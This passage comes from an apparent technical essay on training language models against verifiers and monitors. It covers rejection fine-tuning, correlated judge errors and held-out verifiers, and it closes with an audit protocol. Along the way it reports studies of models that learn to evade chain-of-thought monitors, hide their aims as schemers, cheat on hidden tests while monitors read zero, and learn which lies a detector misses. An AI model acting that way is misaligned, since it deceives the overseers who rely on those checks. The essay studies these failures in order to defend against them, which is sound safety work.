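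$$I = H(\text{output}) - H(\text{output} \mid \text{reasoning}).$$

$H$ stands for uncertainty, so $I$ is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Bakker and Anwar tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning.

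This is a reasonable objection to a blanket rule against rewarding reasoning, but the method can't replace checking whether answers are correct, because reasoning that leads clearly to 75 reveals as much about the model's answer as reasoning that leads clearly to 45.

### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

Rejection fine-tuning lets the verifier influence the prover indirectly, through the choice of training examples. One round has four steps:

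1. The prover writes several solutions to each training problem.
2. The verifier scores them.
3. The developer keeps the best solution to each problem, or every solution above a threshold, and discards the rest.
4. The prover trains to imitate the solutions that remain.

The developer can then repeat the process with the updated prover. Unlike in most reinforcement learning, there is a fixed set of examples to inspect before the weights change, so people can label a sample of them and remove faulty ones. But the prover doesn't train on the rejected solutions, so it gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

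The main attraction of fine-tuning on accepted outputs is a higher yield. In the earlier invented example of scrambled solutions, the prover is right 60% of the time, but out of every 100 outputs, the verifier accepts 18 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. If the prover learned to copy the accepted outputs perfectly, it would be right 82% of the time, and it would need an average of 1.2 draws instead of 5.6 to produce a correct output that the verifier accepts.

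The same verifier would then be useless as a filter. If it consistently gives the same verdict on the same kind of output, it will accept everything the new prover writes, including the 18% that is wrong. The developer has trained both the filter's benefit and its mistakes into the prover.

Assuming perfect copying also overstates accuracy. A prover can learn to lay out its steps from a few thousand examples, but copying the right answer to one problem doesn't give it the right answer to the next. The prover may therefore learn clear writing more easily than correctness, in which case its remaining mistakes will be clearly written too.

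Keeping every output that passes the verifier also biases the training examples toward easy problems. Take the earlier mixture in which half the problems are easy (60% of outputs are correct) and half are hard (5%), with a verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. If the prover writes the same number of solutions to each problem, about four fifths of the accepted examples come from the easy half. About two thirds of the accepted examples from the hard half are wrong. Keeping one solution per problem gives the hard problems equal weight, but the developer then has to keep a wrong solution whenever every candidate is wrong.

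### How the pressure accumulates

Filtering alone draws every candidate from the same prover, whereas each round of rejection fine-tuning after the first draws from a prover trained on the previous round's selections. Suppose the developer keeps the best of every 16 solutions and the prover learns to imitate the selected solutions perfectly. Each output of the new prover is then equivalent to the best of 16 from the original. The best of 16 such outputs is equivalent to the best of 16 × 16 = 256 original ones, and after a third round it is equivalent to the best of 4,096.

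Putting these numbers into the best-of-n formula gives the shift from the original prover. The accuracy column uses the invented example from earlier, where the prover is right 60% of the time and the verifier scores one mistake in a thousand above everything else.

| Rounds | Equivalent filter | Shift (nats) | Accuracy | Draws per training problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 60.0% | 0 |
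| 1 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 98.4% | 16 |
| 2 | Best-of-256 | 4.55 | 77.4% | 32 |
| 3 | Best-of-4,096 | 7.32 | 1.7% | 48 |

Each round moves the prover only 1.84 nats from the previous version, so a developer who compares successive versions sees three equal, fairly modest steps. The total shift is 7.32 nats, more than the sum of the steps, because each selection favours the same outputs as the one before. Three rounds take only 48 draws per training problem, whereas an ordinary filter would need 4,096 draws for every answer to apply the same selection pressure.

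By contrast, the fixed threshold in the earlier example produces a training set that is 99.8% correct. If the prover copies that set perfectly, every output passes in the next round, so further rounds change nothing and the shift stays at about 0.5 nats. This protection disappears if the developer raises the threshold as the scores improve. Keeping the top sixteenth in each of three rounds leaves the top 1/4,096 of the original outputs, and in this example all of those are mistakes.

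Real training is less predictable because the model copies imperfectly and from limited data. With 8,000 problems and 16 draws for each, a mistake that the prover makes once in a million outputs has only about a 12% chance of appearing at all, and an equally rare good solution is just as easily lost. If the mistake does appear and gets the top score, it becomes one of 8,000 training examples, making it 125 times as frequent as it was in the prover's outputs.

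Sullivan and Koller proved that imitation limits how far a model can drift from its examples. This normally offers some protection against unreadable reasoning, because examples written by people keep the model close to human writing. In rejection fine-tuning, however, the prover writes the examples, so what the model imitates changes every round.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers treat greater control as an imperfect warning sign. Because of it, and because models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a recent OpenAI finding that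 GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood Research raises the possibility that if the earlier model's reasoning hid something, the later model may learn to hide it too. A comment on the review adds that even harmless examples could teach a model that its reasoning should look presentable. Both effects are speculative, and the commenter is unsure how much either matters in practice. But they suggest that a developer who keeps graders away from the reasoning could reintroduce the pressure by choosing training examples whose reasoning the verifier scores highly.

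A developer can reduce these risks without giving up rejection fine-tuning. When the correct answers are known, removing every example with a wrong final answer eliminates overrated mistakes like 75, but not flawed reasoning that happens to reach 45. Drawing the candidates from the original prover in every round prevents the selections from compounding. Resetting the weights before each round doesn't prevent this if the examples still come from the latest prover, because those examples already reflect the earlier selections.

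## Training against one verifier and filtering with another

These safeguards slow the prover's adaptation to its verifier but don't stop it. A developer who wants both a prover that writes clearly and a reliable filter can use two verifiers. The training verifier supplies the reward, and a held-out verifier, which isn't used in training, judges only the finished prover's outputs. How much this helps depends on how different the two verifiers' mistakes are.

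### Why approval stops being evidence

A verifier's approval is evidence that a solution is correct only because the verifier approves correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. By the filtering formula, approval multiplies the odds of correctness by $r/f$, and training against the verifier raises the false-positive rate $f$. In the earlier example of training pressure, training raised $f$ to 50%, which reduced the multiplier from 400 to 2.

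Suppose 70% of a prover's outputs are correct after training. The training verifier accepts 98% of the correct outputs and 80% of the incorrect ones. A held-out verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs, and it accepted 15% of incorrect ones when the developer last measured that rate. The table shows these rates applied to 1,000 outputs. All the numbers are invented.

| Outputs | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
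|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Accepted by the training verifier | 686 | 240 | 74% |
| Accepted by both, independent errors | 617 | 36 | 94% |
| Accepted by both, half the errors shared | 617 | 120 | 84% |

The training verifier's approval raises confidence by only four points. If the verifiers' errors are independent, the held-out verifier is no more likely to accept a mistake that the training verifier accepted than any other mistake, and approval from both raises confidence to 94%. In the last row, the held-out verifier accepts half of the mistakes that the training verifier accepted, and approval from both raises confidence to only 84%.

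The last row also means that the 15% rate is out of date, because a held-out verifier that accepted 15% of this prover's 300 mistakes would accept 45, not 120. The developer must have measured the rate on other mistakes, such as those the prover made before training. If the rate were 15% for the trained prover, confidence would be at least 93%, even if all 45 mistakes had also been accepted by the training verifier. So the developer needs to measure the held-out verifier again after training, on mistakes that the training verifier accepted.

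The held-out verifier accepts 71% of the outputs it receives when its errors are independent of the training verifier's, and 80% when it shares half of the training verifier's errors. Without labels, the higher acceptance rate would make the second case look better, although it is worse.

### How alike verifiers' mistakes are

Several studies measure the correlation between the errors of language models used as judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same items. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they carry about as much independent evidence as

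$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges with unrelated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

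Choosing a verifier from another model family helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula, two judges from the same family count as about 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families count as about 1.5. Changing only the prompt helped less than changing the family.

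The most capable models may be an exception. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between three Google Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. These figures are imprecise because they come from 400 pairs of responses, on which the most accurate judges made only about 30 mistakes each. But they fit *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hundreds of models and finds that more accurate ones have more strongly correlated errors. Item difficulty doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since adjusting for it barely changed Hossain and colleagues' result on this dataset.

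A small open model's independence may not make up for its lower accuracy when it serves as the held-out verifier. The small judges in that comparison were right about 66% of the time. In the invented example, a fully independent verifier that correctly judges 66% of correct outputs and 66% of incorrect ones would raise confidence to 85%, barely above the 84% from the more accurate verifier that shares half the training verifier's errors. It would also reject many more correct outputs. On the 400 pairs, adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without small judges.

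Retraining the same model is a poor way to get an independent second verifier. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, and the judges' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. There is less evidence about how training data affects these correlations, because comparisons between model families change both the data and the model.

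Human spot checks seem to add more independence. On Kohli's three datasets, human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, while the models counted as 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favours people, though, because the majority verdict of 100 annotators defined the right answer, so an error that most people make would not be counted. The same deception may also fool both people and models, since solutions that were easier for Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier to judge were also easier for people.

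### When training weakens a verifier it never used

Two verifiers that make different errors before training can make similar errors afterwards. Aether Research tested this in *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* by training Qwen3-8B on programming problems it could cheat on and penalizing it whenever a monitor flagged its output as suspicious. Some monitors were language models that read the text, and others were probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

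Training against a weak language-model monitor also made cheating look less suspicious to the same monitor when it was shown a larger or smaller part of the output. Training against a probe appeared to damage all the language-model monitors, possibly more than it damaged the other probe, though the uncertainty was large. Training against the strong language-model monitor made most of the other monitors better at telling cheating from honest work. The researchers say they could not have predicted the direction of the effects between probes and language models. A difference in method is therefore a reason to expect two verifiers to be independent, but it doesn't prove that they are.

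A held-out monitor can fail in two ways. It may give cheating lower suspicion scores than before but still score it above honest work, in which case a new threshold restores much of the monitor's value. Or it may become worse at telling the two apart. In one run, the probability that a strong monitor ranked a random cheating output as more suspicious than a random honest one fell from 0.996 to 0.810, mainly because honest outputs had begun to look suspicious too. The first kind of failure seemed to be more common. These results come from one small model in one environment, and the individual correlations could easily be different elsewhere.

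### Train against the detector, or save it for validation?

People disagree about whether a developer should train against a good detector. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) makes the clearest argument for reserving it for validation. Suppose 90% of the training recipes a developer might try produce a misaligned model, one with aims the developer doesn't want. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

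If the developer penalizes models during training for failing the test, the misaligned models will probably learn to pass, and the chance that the resulting model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another recipe, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. MacDermott concedes that passing gives little assurance if the test is weak and alignment is rare. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

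In *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, RohanS (2026) argues for training on some detectors and holding out others. Developers already train models to win the approval of people and other models, and RohanS thinks this has worked fairly well, even though that approval is also an imperfect measure of good behaviour. RohanS quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its internal activity. Nanda is more worried about retraining a probe every hundred steps than about training against a fixed one. After training against a fixed probe, a new probe will probably still work, but training against a constantly retrained one may teach the model to be unreadable to probes in general.

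Checkability training also retrains its verifier on the prover's latest deceptive outputs. If Nanda's concern applies here, a new verifier of the same type may be a poor choice to hold out for filtering, even if the prover was never trained against it.

Bronson Schoen, whom RohanS also quotes, replies to Nanda that the whole case depends on a held-out detector that training hasn't compromised. Schoen expects developers to assume a useful method doesn't hide misbehaviour until someone proves it does, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

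Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, provide evidence for both approaches. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on simulated preferences that gave 1 point for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that the detector missed and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that cannot tell which ones will be caught gets an average reward of $2 - 3t$ for lying, which is more than the reward for truth only when $t$ is less than a third.

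With reinforcement learning, however, models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies in the original data. They had learned which lies the detector missed, so its measured accuracy no longer applied. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied only 8% of the time. A stronger KL penalty also kept models honest, and so did training on a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, strong regularization towards an honest model, and additional held-out monitoring. They used a single dataset, and they doubt that such strong regularization is practical for frontier models.

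### A model of the choice

*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a way to compare these positions. The post divides the models that training might produce into aligned models ($A$), schemers that the monitor can catch ($W$) and schemers that it can't ($S$). (A schemer is a misaligned model that hides its aims.) Training against the monitor eliminates $W$ and multiplies the ratio of $A$ to $S$ by a factor $R$. The probability of an undetectable schemer after training is then

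$$\frac{P(S)}{P(S) + R\,P(A)},$$

which is no higher than before only if

$$R \geq 1 + \frac{P(W)}{P(A)}.$$

In the post's example, the monitor catches 60% of models, 30% are aligned and 10% are undetectable schemers, so $R$ must be at least 3. If $R$ is 1, the chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer rises from 10% to 25%.

This threshold applies when the alternative to training is leaving the model alone. If the developer can instead discard every model the monitor catches and start again, the threshold falls to $R = 1$, because discarding also leaves only $A$ and $S$, in their original ratio. In MacDermott's example, $R$ is 0.1, because there are 10 aligned models for every 9 undetectable misaligned ones before training and 10 for every 90 afterwards. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that $R$ can be much higher with an accurate detector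 and a strong KL penalty, so the disagreement is largely about the size of $R$ in practice.

The same reasoning applies to solutions, with correct solutions in place of aligned models and mistakes divided into those the training verifier catches and those it misses. Correctness is easier to study than scheming because labels can reveal the mistakes the verifier misses. For scheming, the post suggests training against some monitors and evaluating with others. One commenter doubts that researchers have enough uncorrelated monitors for this and objects that training against a monitor ruins it as a measuring device. Another thinks training is reasonable for frequent failures that each do little harm, since continuing to observe them is of little use.

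### A reading of zero

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether a low suspicion score after training shows that a model behaves well. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems where one visible test determined the reward. Hidden tests checked whether a program worked more generally, and a program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as cheating.

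The researchers trained three provers against each of three monitors that had passed the same check before training. Two of the monitors estimate how early in its reasoning the prover settles on its final answer. All six provers trained against these two monitors ended with a median suspicion score of zero, but three of them cheated on 9% to 16% of outputs and the other three on 88% to 94%. For one monitor, the prover that cheated most had the lowest average suspicion score.

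The third monitor, a probe, gave readings of almost zero from the first recorded step, and all three provers trained against it cheated at least 95% of the time. The researchers had validated the probe at one position in the text, but the training system read it at another, where it gave no useful signal. A developer can catch this kind of error by running the monitor on known examples exactly as training will run it.

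The study shows that a zero can accompany very different behaviour, but three runs per monitor are too few to show how often this happens. Zhou and Tao also note that their reward made low scores easy to reach and that they used a weak KL penalty. They conclude that developers need to check behaviour independently of the monitor, as the hidden tests did in this experiment. For a prover that solves problems, the equivalent is a set of labelled problems kept out of training.

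### Retraining until the held-out verifier approves

Holding out a verifier doesn't help for long if the developer retrains the prover every time the verifier rejects it. MacDermott's 50% applies to each new attempt only if the recipes succeed or fail independently, and a commenter on his post points out that they may succeed or fail together.

Suppose that either a fifth of the recipes work or none do, with equal probability. On average, 10% work, as before, and a model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first nine attempts fail and the tenth passes, the tenth model has only about a 21% chance of being aligned, because nine failures suggest that none of the recipes work and that the tenth model is misaligned but passed by mistake.

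Developers also learn from the held-out verifier's rejections. If they respond by adjusting the reward, choosing another checkpoint or adding training examples, they favour provers that this verifier accepts, including those whose mistakes it misses. Its verdicts therefore influence training even though the prover receives no gradient from it. MacDermott acknowledges that developers can overfit to a validation test in this way, but he thinks the problem is much smaller than with direct training.

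Aether Research found that monitors tend to degrade gradually, so running the held-out test a few times during training could catch the decline early, but it warns that this can easily turn into optimizing against the test. A sensible compromise is to fix the number of checks in advance and use them only to decide whether to stop. Once a verdict has influenced a change to the training, the developer should count that verifier as a training verifier and audit the next prover with a new one.

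### A combined protocol

The order of the steps matters, because a developer who has seen the results can always find a reason to move the threshold.

1. **Split the labels.** Divide the labelled problems into separate sets for training the verifier, training the prover, calibrating the held-out verifier and running the final audit. Keep all solutions to the same problem in the same set.

2. **Reserve a verifier.** Prefer a different model family and, if possible, a different method, such as running tests instead of reading the solution. Check on the original prover's mistakes that it catches what the training verifier misses. Keep it away from the reward, the choice of checkpoints and the selection of training examples.

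3. **Decide what will stop deployment.** Write down the required precision, the smallest acceptable yield and the number of audits allowed. In the invented example, if 90% of the outputs that both verifiers accept must be correct, the held-out verifier can accept at most 29% of the mistakes that fooled the training verifier.

4. **Train the prover.** Use labels in the reward where they exist, keep a KL penalty, and watch for the warning signs described earlier. Save checkpoints so that there is an earlier prover to return to.

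5. **Audit the finished prover.** Reset the held-out verifier's threshold on the calibration problems, using the new prover's outputs. Then label outputs to the audit problems that the training verifier accepts until 100 of them turn out to be wrong, which would take about 390 outputs in the example. If the held-out verifier accepts 19 or fewer of the 100, its true rate is probably below 29%. Have people check the reasoning in a random sample as well, since a right answer can hide a wrong step. If the prover fails, don't deploy it. An earlier checkpoint or the original prover with a filter may still be usable, but it needs its own audit.

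6. **Filter with the held-out verifier.** Run it on every output and abstain or escalate when nothing passes. Continue to label random samples of accepted and rejected outputs, and suspend the system if precision falls below the limit from step 3. If accepted outputs later become training data, reserve a new verifier before that training begins.
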